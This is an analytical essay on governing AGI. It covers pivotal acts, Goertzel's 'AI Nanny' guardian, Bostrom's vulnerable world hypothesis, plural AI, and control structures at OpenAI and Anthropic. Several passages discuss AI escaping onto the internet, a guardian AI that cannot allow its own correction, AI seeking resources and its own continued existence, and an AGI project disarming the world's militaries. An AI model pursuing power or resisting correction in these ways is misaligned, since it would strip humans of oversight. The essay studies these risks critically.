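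Rivals would find out about the plan, since employees change jobs and talk. Critch expects them to race harder, both to keep some control over the future and to see their own theories of safety applied. They would also fear for their physical safety. Everyone else would therefore have a reason to strike before the AI is ready, which would give the laboratory a reason to hurry. Von Neumann used similar reasoning when he said "why not today" about bombing the Soviet Union, but here there are more players and it is less certain who is ahead.

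Defenders of the pivotal act reply that Critch lists the harms of acting alone without comparing them with the odds of persuading every major government. They think acting alone is so much more likely to succeed that the harms hardly matter. They may underrate how soon the harms begin, because a laboratory that frightens its rivals can make the world more dangerous even if it never carries out the act.

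Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other AGI projects run, one of them will probably turn out unsafe. But he denies that the first lab to build AGI must therefore be the one to stop the others. Before reaching AGI, he argues, that lab would probably develop other startling abilities. It could demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. Critch does want humanity to have some means of disabling hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI had escaped onto the internet, but he doesn't want AGI companies to plan it.

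Critch's alternative, set out in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), is for many institutions to bring about the outcome that a pivotal act aims at, each making part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it. He concedes that coordinating so many actors would be very difficult and might fail. But the change would come piece by piece, and no lab would have to staff itself with people willing to attack others.

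Yudkowsky replied in a comment below the essay. He asked Critch to say more about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the devices, how it would watch every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a vague proposal only sounds less scary.

Yudkowsky is right that dividing up the work of building such a system does not settle who controls it afterwards, and that the danger would remain if any country could opt out. But enforcement would not require a single ruler if each state controlled the devices on its own soil and several states had to agree before any of them acted abroad. Critch does not explain how such a group would handle a nuclear power that stayed out.

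The two also disagree about whether evidence persuades governments to act. One reader of Critch's first essay observed that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Others brought up gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The danger of a plague is easy to understand, and far less money depends on this research than on AI, yet years of warnings had not produced a worldwide ban. This is a good reason to doubt that demonstrations alone would be enough, but it doesn't show that the laboratory's plan is any better. Yudkowsky's own institute has since moved some way towards Critch's position. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would have a coalition of states do the stopping, starting before anyone has an AGI to use against the others.

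### Christiano's doubts and Kosoy's question

Christiano shares some of Yudkowsky's fears but considers the search for a single decisive act misguided. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he grants that AI could irreversibly disempower humanity, perhaps abruptly, and that getting countries to refrain from building powerful AI is a hard problem of a kind they have often failed to solve. He argues that safe AIs could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as speeding up alignment research, showing convincingly what an unsafe AI might do, and taking opportunities that an unsafe AI would otherwise have used to grow.

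This depends on gradual progress. Christiano expects that before any AI can easily overpower humanity, slightly weaker ones will have transformed research, including alignment research. If Yudkowsky is right that abilities will jump, there may be no period in which AIs are able to help but still too weak to be deadly.

Christiano also objects that the laboratory would need overwhelming force to carry out even a fairly limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers, and that the same force "would also let them arbitrarily dictate a new world order". He thinks existing states would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. He finds it strange to prefer this route to ordinary politics when Yudkowsky believes that building such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world. He says that success through politics would be historically unusual, but that its odds are still much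 better than the odds Yudkowsky gives for survival.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy noticed that these critics tend to assume gradual progress and several competitors. She asked what a laboratory should do if one project leaps ahead and nobody can organise a trustworthy multinational effort. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that alignment would not remove the pressure to act, because once several groups have obedient AGIs that can improve themselves, whoever attacks first will probably win. It concludes that the first group to control such an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act even if it is risky.

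Kosoy's answer is a set of public commitments. The most important is that nobody should predictably regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. The laboratory would obey international law, with narrow exceptions, mainly to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. It would pay for economic damage it caused, avoid changing the balance of power between states except in extreme cases, and use superhuman persuasion only to make valid arguments for true conclusions.

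A laboratory in that position would do well to follow this advice, but it would need a more trustworthy AI than Yudkowsky's genie, one that could find plans that kept every promise at once. It would also have to be right about being so far ahead. If it was wrong, and broke the law to stop a project that others could have contained, it might start the conflict it feared. Since nobody could hold the laboratory to its promises, it alone would judge whether a catastrophe was near enough to justify an exception.

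### Fixing the plan makes the laboratory harder to check

Most of these objections concern feasibility. The laboratory may fail to align its AI, its rivals or its government may stop it first, and the factories will be running again in about two years. These problems would arise even if everyone at the laboratory had good intentions. They also make a singleton less likely, because a failed act leaves no human in supreme power, although it could leave an uncontrolled AI in that position. Christiano's remark about a new world order, by contrast, matters most if the plan succeeds. Critch's point about hiring applies whether the plan fails or succeeds. Staff chosen for their willingness to use force may wreck the project, and if they don't, they will hold the power afterwards.

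Solving the practical problems worsens the risk of a single unchecked decision-maker. To avoid a pre-emptive attack, the lab would have to hide its intentions from the governments and voters who might have restrained it. To survive retaliation, it would have to be beyond anyone's power to punish, and it would have to stay that way for years to prevent rivals from rebuilding.

The remaining option is restraint from within the project. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Moral hazards in AGI development*, warns that the directors of an AGI might declare themselves "God-Emperors", and that overseers could be just as tempted. He suggests requiring the programmers and a separate body of overseers to agree to every task, but recognizes that this fails if either side could soon build a version that obeyed it alone, for example within a month. Limiting the AI's design also does not limit the people who give it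 orders. Arbital acknowledges that a genie's owners are tempted for as long as they use it, while a sovereign's makers are tempted mainly during development.

Soares hopes that the values of the people who carry out the pivotal act will hardly matter, because they will give the decision away. He writes that serious alignment researchers take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted, and that people sane and competent enough to save the world will also tend to be willing to give up the power they gained by doing so. Critch's account of who would join such a project suggests nearly the opposite. Soares may be right about his colleagues, but he is judging them by what they say while they have no such power, and a company's directors or a government could overrule them. Choosing the "healthy process" would also be a large decision. Soares distrusts committees and does not think an immediate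 vote of all humanity would work, so the lab would have to choose who decides the future, and on what terms.

There is no set date for the lab to hand over power. Soares wants the period of thinking to be as short as possible, provided that nobody makes lasting decisions until the danger has passed, and the lab would presumably decide when that was. The lab also couldn't simply give up its role. Unless everyone had learned to build AGI safely, or some other body could take over the policing, switching off the genie would bring back the original danger, with new factories opening and better algorithms to run on their chips.

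## A permanent AI guardian against other AIs

A laboratory that carries out a pivotal act may unintentionally end up policing the world's computers for years. Some writers propose planning for this from the start and giving the job to a machine. A machine doesn't retire or lose interest, which matters because the knowledge of how to build a dangerous AI never goes away. The best-known design is the "AI Nanny" from AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011).

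### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel argues that nobody knows how to build an AI that could improve itself far beyond human level and still treat people well. Meanwhile, other technology keeps advancing, so doing great damage takes less money and skill each year, and governments are too slow to keep watch. He also thinks a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable. He therefore proposes building a machine only somewhat smarter than people to guard them while they work on the harder problem. In 2011 he thought researchers could build one within a couple of decades if they really tried.

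The Nanny would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems covering the internet and the physical world. It would also control a huge number of robots, along with robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation in people's homes. Its makers would give it an explicit set of goals:

1. It has a strong inhibition against changing these goals.
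2. It has a strong inhibition against rapidly changing its own intelligence.
3. It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful things such as food, housing and computers.
5. It must stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving the rest of this list.
6. It has a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
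7. It must keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals.

Such a machine would have both of Bostrom's powers from its first day. Nobody could threaten its supremacy, and it would control much of what people need to live. Goertzel accepts that installing it would take something like a world government. Either one party would impose it without asking, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they do now. He calls the idea odious and irritating, but defends it the way he defends government, which he also finds odious but thinks people need.

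The physicist Max Tegmark describes a narrower guardian in *Life 3.0* (2017). His "gatekeeper" is a superintelligence whose only goal is to stop anyone from creating another, while interfering as little as necessary. It would not cure diseases or build houses, and it would never hand over to a successor. Bostrom warns against assuming that a machine in this position would have the faults of large bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. A gatekeeper might therefore use only the first of Bostrom's two powers.

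A gatekeeper would still need to watch almost everything. If better algorithms eventually let a household computer do the work of a data centre, as Scher and colleagues fear, the gatekeeper would have to monitor what household computers were running. It would differ from the Nanny in how much it intervened.

### The argument from easy destruction

The best reason to want a guardian comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), although the paper is about policing and government in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't uninvent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball so far through luck.

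His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal, and they have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

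To show how this could happen, Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing, and somebody else would have discovered it anyway. No government could have removed all the glass and metal from the world, and threats of punishment would not have deterred people who were willing to die. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

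Bostrom guesses that reforming half of the would-be attackers would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He does not know whether the next invention would let an attacker kill a million people or a billion, and across most of that range, half as many attackers would still be far too many.

States pose a different problem because each might attack out of fear if a new weapon gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, even though all of them would prefer that nobody did. Bostrom suggests that a race to superintelligence could work like this, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. Preventing these outcomes would take an authority able to overrule states, not just better domestic policing.

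Bostrom concludes that a general defence needs extremely effective policing within states and strong government above them. Both must be in place early, because a surveillance system takes years to build and the warning before a disaster might last only days. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that covering the whole world, at $140 per person per year, would cost less than 1 percent of world output.

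He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that destruction is becoming so much easier and warns against relying too heavily on government. The case for a guardian depends on how likely it is that such an invention exists, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

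The argument also fits the Nanny much better than the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper would ignore someone making a plague in a garage, since a plague is not a superintelligence, so anyone who wants a guardian because of black balls has to accept the more powerful Nanny. Bostrom also limits his case for policing to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as blowing up a city. Some of the world's largest companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, so a guardian against AI would have to overrule far more people than one that only stopped such attacks.

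### In bad hands

Bostrom acknowledges that the same apparatus could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who believed that everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would also create a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the new rulers would not have to allow experiments that could show a better way.

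Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and not using it fully until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because even an idle system would be dangerous, since someone may later activate it. As a partial remedy, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, and showing each official only the information the task requires. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

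A tyrant would need the officers of Bostrom's Panopticon to obey. Goertzel's Nanny is a machine with no officers who could refuse an order, so either someone who could command it would be in control or nobody would. Goertzel considers the possibility that its developers would secretly program it to obey only them. He replies that they would have good reason not to, because others who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. But that is a reason to hide the password well, and developers who had not done this would face the same danger. His other suggestion, that an open, international and democratic project should build the Nanny, is more convincing, but it needs cooperation between governments that he admits does not yet exist.

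### Who decides what the limits mean

If nobody can command the guardian, only its own goals can restrain it, and Goertzel thinks they could. He argues that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to become greedy. He also rejects AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI will seek resources and power. He thinks it applies to an AI competing with others of similar strength, whereas the Nanny would have no equals.

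In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling AGI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) read Omohundro differently. On their reading, an AI might seek extra resources and continued existence even without competitors, because these help with nearly any goal. They also doubt that programmed restrictions would work, because an AI may treat a restriction as another obstacle to its goal. A machine inhibited from quickly improving itself could build a copy without the inhibition. They think such limits could still help with less sophisticated systems. They conclude that the Nanny has promise, but that it is unclear whether anyone could make it work.

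Even if the machine sincerely obeys its goals, it must still decide what they mean. The inhibition against acts that most people "would oppose" refers to what people would think if they knew about the act in advance, so the Nanny has to predict an opinion that nobody has yet formed. That opinion may depend on how much people learn and who explains it to them, and it may change within a year. Sotala and Yampolskiy find the same problem in schemes for teaching an AI what humanity would want if people knew more. There may be several valid ways to work that out and no objective basis for choosing between them.

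Goertzel wanted the Nanny because it seemed easier than giving a vastly more powerful AI the right values. But predicting what most of humanity would oppose is a smaller version of the same problem. The wiki entry *Nanny AI* reports that the AI risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of building a friendly AI. This may overstate the difficulty, since a rough test of majority opinion could be easier to program than a full account of what people value. But a rough test would be less safe, because it would not protect anyone whom a strong majority was content to see harmed.

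The gatekeeper would find it similarly hard to decide how much interference is "necessary". Occasional inspections of chip factories might be enough to stop most projects, but to stop every project for ever, it might have to close whole fields of research or discourage children from studying them. Because a single failure would be permanent, a gatekeeper that took its goal seriously would lean towards interfering more. It would also be the only judge of whether it had gone too far.

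The list of goals also reflects Goertzel's own values. He wants to live forever in several copies, some of which would merge with superhuman minds, and his Nanny would work to abolish involuntary death and eventually put a more intelligent AI in charge. Many people might never want such a successor. If a strong majority opposed the handover, the Nanny would have to violate either its duty to hand over control or its inhibition against acts that a strong majority opposes. Goertzel does not say which takes priority, though he calls his list a simplified sketch.

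### Why a guardian can't allow its own correction

If the guardian's goals turned out to be wrong, changing them would conflict with its purpose, because a guardian with new goals is a new AI of similar power, which is what the guardian exists to prevent. If changes were allowed, a government that wanted its own superintelligence could try to persuade, trick or force the guardian into accepting new instructions instead of building one in secret. A guardian that refused all changes would prevent this, but it would also refuse corrections from people who had found a real mistake.

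Goertzel's remedy is to instruct the Nanny to keep an open mind about whether it has misread its goals. He concedes that it could misread this instruction too, and then close its mind to the possibility that it has misread the rest. The instruction might make the Nanny listen if it had misunderstood its makers, but if they had asked for the wrong thing and it had understood them perfectly, it would have no misreading to correct. Goertzel imagines a critic asking what would happen if somebody noticed a fatal flaw in the whole approach soon after the Nanny began its work, and his entire answer is "Oops."

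He says the right question is whether the project would be better than the alternatives, which is fair. He also recommends learning how a Nanny behaves before giving it much power. But the makers of a weak Nanny under human supervision can still switch it off, so its good behaviour would be limited evidence of how a Nanny would behave if nobody could switch it off.

Bostrom's idea of requiring consent from several independent parties suggests a compromise, in which the guardian would accept a correction only if, say, a large majority of governments approved it. This would make mistakes easier to repair, but it would also put governments back in charge of the guardian, so the world's safety would again depend on people whom a rival could bribe, threaten or replace. Requiring more governments to agree would make the guardian harder to capture, but it would also make it easier for a few governments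 to block a necessary repair.

### The 200-year term

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. His main safeguard against permanent rule is a 200-year term, a length he calls somewhat arbitrary.

The clause works only if the machine measures time as people do. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat other researchers' example of an AI that is allowed to kill someone painlessly if that person will die within a microsecond anyway. Its makers would not want it to redefine millennia as seconds. An AI with a deadline could redefine time in the same way if some other goal gave it a reason to stay.

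A more serious difficulty is that someone must develop the successor while the Nanny is blocking technologies that could threaten it, and an AI able to take control of the world from the Nanny is plainly such a technology. The Nanny would have to make an exception, and would thereby choose which of the competing designs, if any, took over. Research on the successor would also have to stay theoretical for a long time, because fully testing a design would mean building what the Nanny was there to stop.

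The term is also inflexible. If researchers found a safe design after 20 years, Goertzel would advise them to wait patiently for the remaining 180. If they had found nothing after 200 years, he would consider relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries. If people renewed the term whenever the danger remained, it could last forever, and after two centuries nobody alive would remember life without a guardian. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's journal paper, allows for a version that would hold off runaway AI progress eternally.

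Even if the Nanny gave up control on time, it would have to hand it to a more intelligent AI rather than return it to people. The singleton would continue under this stronger AI, which would be benevolent if the research had gone well. But people would be no more able to remove the new AI than they had been to remove the Nanny.

### Many AIs in place of one guardian

In *Plural AI*, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) opposes having any guardian. Naam, whose family left a dictatorship in Egypt when he was three, considers concentrated power the greatest risk and thinks spreading AI widely would make people safer. He argues that if everyone depends on one system, its flaws endanger everyone, whereas many independent models are unlikely to share the same blind spot. People could also use AIs from different makers to check one another. Naam compares AI to the printing press rather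 than to nuclear weapons, and cites a papal bull of 1501 that called for full control of the presses because they could spread evil as well as useful books.

In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam puts the burden of proof on those who want a singleton. He expects accidents and malicious use in a plural world, as with earlier technologies. But he argues that the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, while more than a century of history supports the fear of concentrated power. This is a good argument against accepting a guardian on weak evidence. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, who argues that a long run of survivable inventions is little evidence that the next one will be survivable.

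A plural world might not last. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI has advanced by using ever more computing power, data and electricity, so the systems are getting bigger and fewer parties can afford them. Power could therefore concentrate by default, whether in a few companies or in the AI itself. According to Jang's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*, researchers at Google DeepMind expect something more dispersed. Large models are expensive and most tasks don't need them, so companies have reason to combine many cheap, specialised agents, and general intelligence might first appear in such a group. That would suit Naam, but it would also make a gatekeeper's work harder, because no single machine in the group would have to be a superintelligence.

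The ability of many AIs to contain a dangerous one depends partly on which are more capable. *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best models anyone can download trail the best private ones by about six months. If the private models were safe and a downloadable one was not, the private models' makers would have those months to prepare. The essay describes people using AI to do harm, for instance with biological weapons, as a greater concern.

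Competition could also make the AIs care less about people. A speaker in *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) argues that if the most powerful AIs don't have stable values that include looking after humans, those that devote fewer resources to humans will gradually outcompete the rest. The speaker's model of a good outcome is the Culture, a fictional civilisation run by many AIs called Minds. If one Mind did something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it. The speaker regards the Culture as a kind of singleton because the Minds share their values, which fits Bostrom's remark that a common moral code could be a singleton.

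The AI safety researcher davidad expects something similar in real life. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, davidad predicts that rogue AIs will appear, but that many well-behaved AIs will form a defensive coalition, using mathematical proofs to establish trust. Such a coalition could stop dangerous AIs without putting one machine in charge. People would then rely on the AIs to agree enough to act together while still differing enough to catch one another's mistakes. If they all shared a mistaken view of what humans need, having many of them would offer little protection.

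Naam has said he would change his mind if he believed that "an AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk". Yudkowsky does believe that, so the two disagree about what AI can do at least as much as about the value of freedom. Some evidence could arrive before a catastrophe, for example if an AI escaped and kept running for weeks while other AIs hunted for it. But Naam's condition is about a model acting by itself, whereas Bostrom's argument applies even if AI is only a tool that makes one person in a million deadly. Naam mainly proposes to counter misuse by giving defenders AI too. He thinks software defence will win in the long run, though he expects break-ins to get worse first. But protecting eight billion people from a new disease would take much longer than patching software, which a company can do overnight.

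## The first AGI project as a de facto world government

An AI project might come to rule the world even if no one had planned a pivotal act or a guardian. It would only have to reach AGI well before everyone else and keep control of it. OpenAI's founders worried about this from the start, first about Google and later about one another.

### OpenAI and the "AGI dictatorship"

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then a start-up investor, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If so, he suggested, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection released by OpenAI and through a lawsuit. By the end of 2015 Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and others had founded OpenAI as a nonprofit.

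In 2017 OpenAI's founders realised that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing, and began negotiating over a company that could raise the money. OpenAI (2024) published emails from these talks to defend itself against Musk, so the selection suits its case, but the emails state his demands explicitly. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, the post of chief executive, and a board that would "unequivocally" give him initial control. He said his control would fade quickly as the board grew to twelve members, or to sixteen "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". At that size he would have about a quarter of the influence. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, and Musk would have the right to appoint four, so he could have stopped the board from growing and kept control.

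On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, and thought it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator instead.

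They also rejected his view that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because they thought the company would matter much more than any individual once it was on track to AGI. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him how AGI connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of money had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit. The for-profit plan lapsed. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left in February 2018. A year later OpenAI created a capped-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. The founders had avoided giving one man control, but they had not agreed on who could remove the project's leader.

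That question came up in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, by then chief executive. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that he returned five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, and that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Most of the staff had threatened to leave. Musk was right that the ability to leave was a source of power, at least while the company depended on people, but here it protected the chief executive from the board.

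Musk sued in 2024, and the trial in spring 2026 added testimony about the old negotiations. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Altman told the court the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He recalled that the others asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and Musk said it might pass to his children. KION reported that Altman also testified he had not believed Musk would reduce his control over time, because in his experience leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

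Altman was a defendant and Musk's competitor, so his account is hardly neutral. Other witnesses raised doubts about whether he would be a good guardian himself. Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and the former director Helen Toner described Altman's resistance to board oversight. The court did not settle these questions, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge agreed. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that the case ended before jurors could consider whether the founders had broken their promises.

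### A promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI addresses the danger of a race by promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. According to TIME, most of the charter was written by Dario Amodei, who was then OpenAI's vice president for research and now heads its rival Anthropic.

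If every laboratory kept such a promise, nobody would have to stop the others by force. But the leader would gain its rivals' staff and perhaps their computers, and would lose the competitors best able to notice if it misbehaved. The clause addresses the carelessness that racing causes, but it makes concentrated power more likely. It also relies on OpenAI to judge whether a competitor is safe and well-intentioned, although the people judging would be that competitor's fiercest rivals.

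It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left it out, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside, but the company kept the charter on its website with the clause intact. The new principles say only that OpenAI expects that it will sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. They also say that power should be decentralised among people rather than held by a few companies that control superintelligence. That aim is hard to combine with a plan for the leading laboratories to merge their efforts.

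### Who can remove whom at Anthropic

Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave it a more complex structure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October to sell shares to the public, describes how control is divided between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A holding company belonging to the seven founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

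Public investors therefore can't outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the special share. Four of the seven can therefore decide. Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* explains that if no majority agrees, the share follows the split among public shareholders.

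The trust, which appears to be the body that could restrain the founders, can dismiss the chief executive only by acting through the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a partly automated summary of an Associated Press report, the trust elects three of the seven directors on its own, and the founders' votes decide three more. The trust also nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a nominating committee that the founders will probably control must approve that director's appointment or removal. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* confirms that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on this committee.

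If those numbers are right, the trust needs the vote of at least one director whom the founders elected or their committee approved to form a majority against Dario Amodei. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic.

If fewer than three founders remain in the holding company for 90 days, their special share disappears after a 450-day transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would matter much more once the founders' share is gone. But that could be decades away, and the founders may well have built AGI by then.

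This structure protects Anthropic from a hostile buyer better than it protects the public from Anthropic's founders. Seven founders who must agree are still a better check than one man with a majority. The company also remains subject to American law, but the law can restrain it only while the state is stronger than the company.

### From AGI project to government

*AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, published it as a short, explicitly unfinished note.

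If the first AGI project knows how to align its AI, it must decide what the AI will obey. It would probably write a constitution for the AI and give its own governing board final authority to interpret and amend it. The board would then control this AI and every later system that the project built with it.

An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI improves AI so quickly that AGI soon leads to superintelligence. Unless others step in quickly, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that the project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and claim the resources of space. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

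From then on, the project decides what happens to the world. It could publish its AI or hand it to elected leaders, but only if it chose to.

The project would probably stop its rivals early, because all its other advantages depend on staying ahead. Even well-meaning directors would want to do this if they shared Yudkowsky's fear of a careless competitor. Unlike a laboratory that becomes dominant through a pivotal act, the project would already be dominant enough to stop everyone else. Banning rivals would then make its dominance permanent.

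Forethought makes the outcome depend on three conditions:

- **Speed.** If AI compressed ten years of progress into one, a competitor six months behind would be working with technology five years out of date. At today's pace it would merely have last spring's model.
- **Scale.** Rapid progress must continue for long enough to produce overwhelming abilities. If it levels off early, the competitor reaches the same level six months later and the lead disappears.
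- **Concentration.** The project must be able to do most of this without outside help. A project that rents its computers or buys its chips abroad can be cut off by its suppliers.

Today's AI companies need outside help, which is a serious obstacle to acting as a de facto government. thezvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at about $800 billion, and Amazon and Google are both suppliers and shareholders of the company. A laboratory that suddenly started acting like a government would need these firms to keep its data centres running, at least until its own robots could build and power new ones.

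Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but says only that nobody can rule out one that is very fast, very long and very concentrated. That possibility is enough to justify preparing for it, but doesn't show that a world government is the likely result. The doubts about whether even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power also apply here.

A private company is the least likely to become a de facto world government, because its own government has far more military power and can monitor it or take it over. A national government's project has no such authority above it, though foreign countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment until they got access to the AI. A coalition of governments would be even harder to resist, because it would have more military power than any one member, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer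 strong countries outside.

### A coalition of democracies

Forethought recommends that such a coalition build AGI first, even though the coalition is the arrangement most likely to end up governing the world. Forethought mainly wants to avoid autocracy, and considers a shared world government much less dangerous than one with a single ruler. It adds that these features are desirable only insofar as the world-government scenario is a serious possibility, and that other considerations might outweigh them.

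Forethought prefers governments to companies because corporate boards weren't designed to govern political power and haven't been tested at it. A company's AI might obey the chief executive rather than the board. Even if it obeyed the board, the chief executive could outwit the directors, collude with them, or ignore them after gaining control of AGI. Forethought also expects a government to seize a private project as it nears success, and thinks a planned public project would be better than a hasty takeover.

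The note only partly acknowledges a drawback of this argument. A government that runs a laboratory is no longer an outside regulator that can close it, and would have to rely on its courts, legislature and partners to restrain the laboratory.

The coalition would consist of democracies, each with a fixed share of the votes. Forethought wants the shares fixed so that a country can't gain votes by multiplying its citizens, either with artificial wombs and robot child-carers or by creating digital people. It wants the shares weighted because, with one vote per country, people in about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much power as an American. Weighting might also persuade the United States to join. But fixed weights could become badly out of proportion as populations changed, a problem Forethought leaves unsolved.

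Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would not violate their sovereignty. Otherwise they might steal the AI, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or bomb the project's data centres. The benefits could start at once, but the assurances would be hard to make credible. Outsiders have most reason to fear the coalition once it has a decisive advantage, when nobody could punish it for breaking its promises. Giving them leverage over the project, such as control of a necessary part of the supply chain, would make the assurances more believable but would also weaken the coalition's ability to stop them from building rival AI.

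### One ruler, a hundred million or eight billion

Forethought defends excluding most countries partly with arithmetic. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people represented is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Expanding from hundreds of millions to all eight billion people adds only about one more. So if the aim is to represent many moral outlooks, most of the improvement comes from avoiding a dictator.

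| Change in the number of people represented | Multiplied by | Orders of magnitude | People added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 million | 100 million | 8 | about 100 million |
| 100 million to 8 billion | 80 | 1.9 | 7.9 billion |
| 800 million to 8 billion | 10 | 1 | 7.2 billion |

The last step adds one order of magnitude only if the coalition already represents about 800 million people. If it represents a hundred million, the last step adds nearly two. This is a small correction, and eight orders of magnitude is still much more than two.

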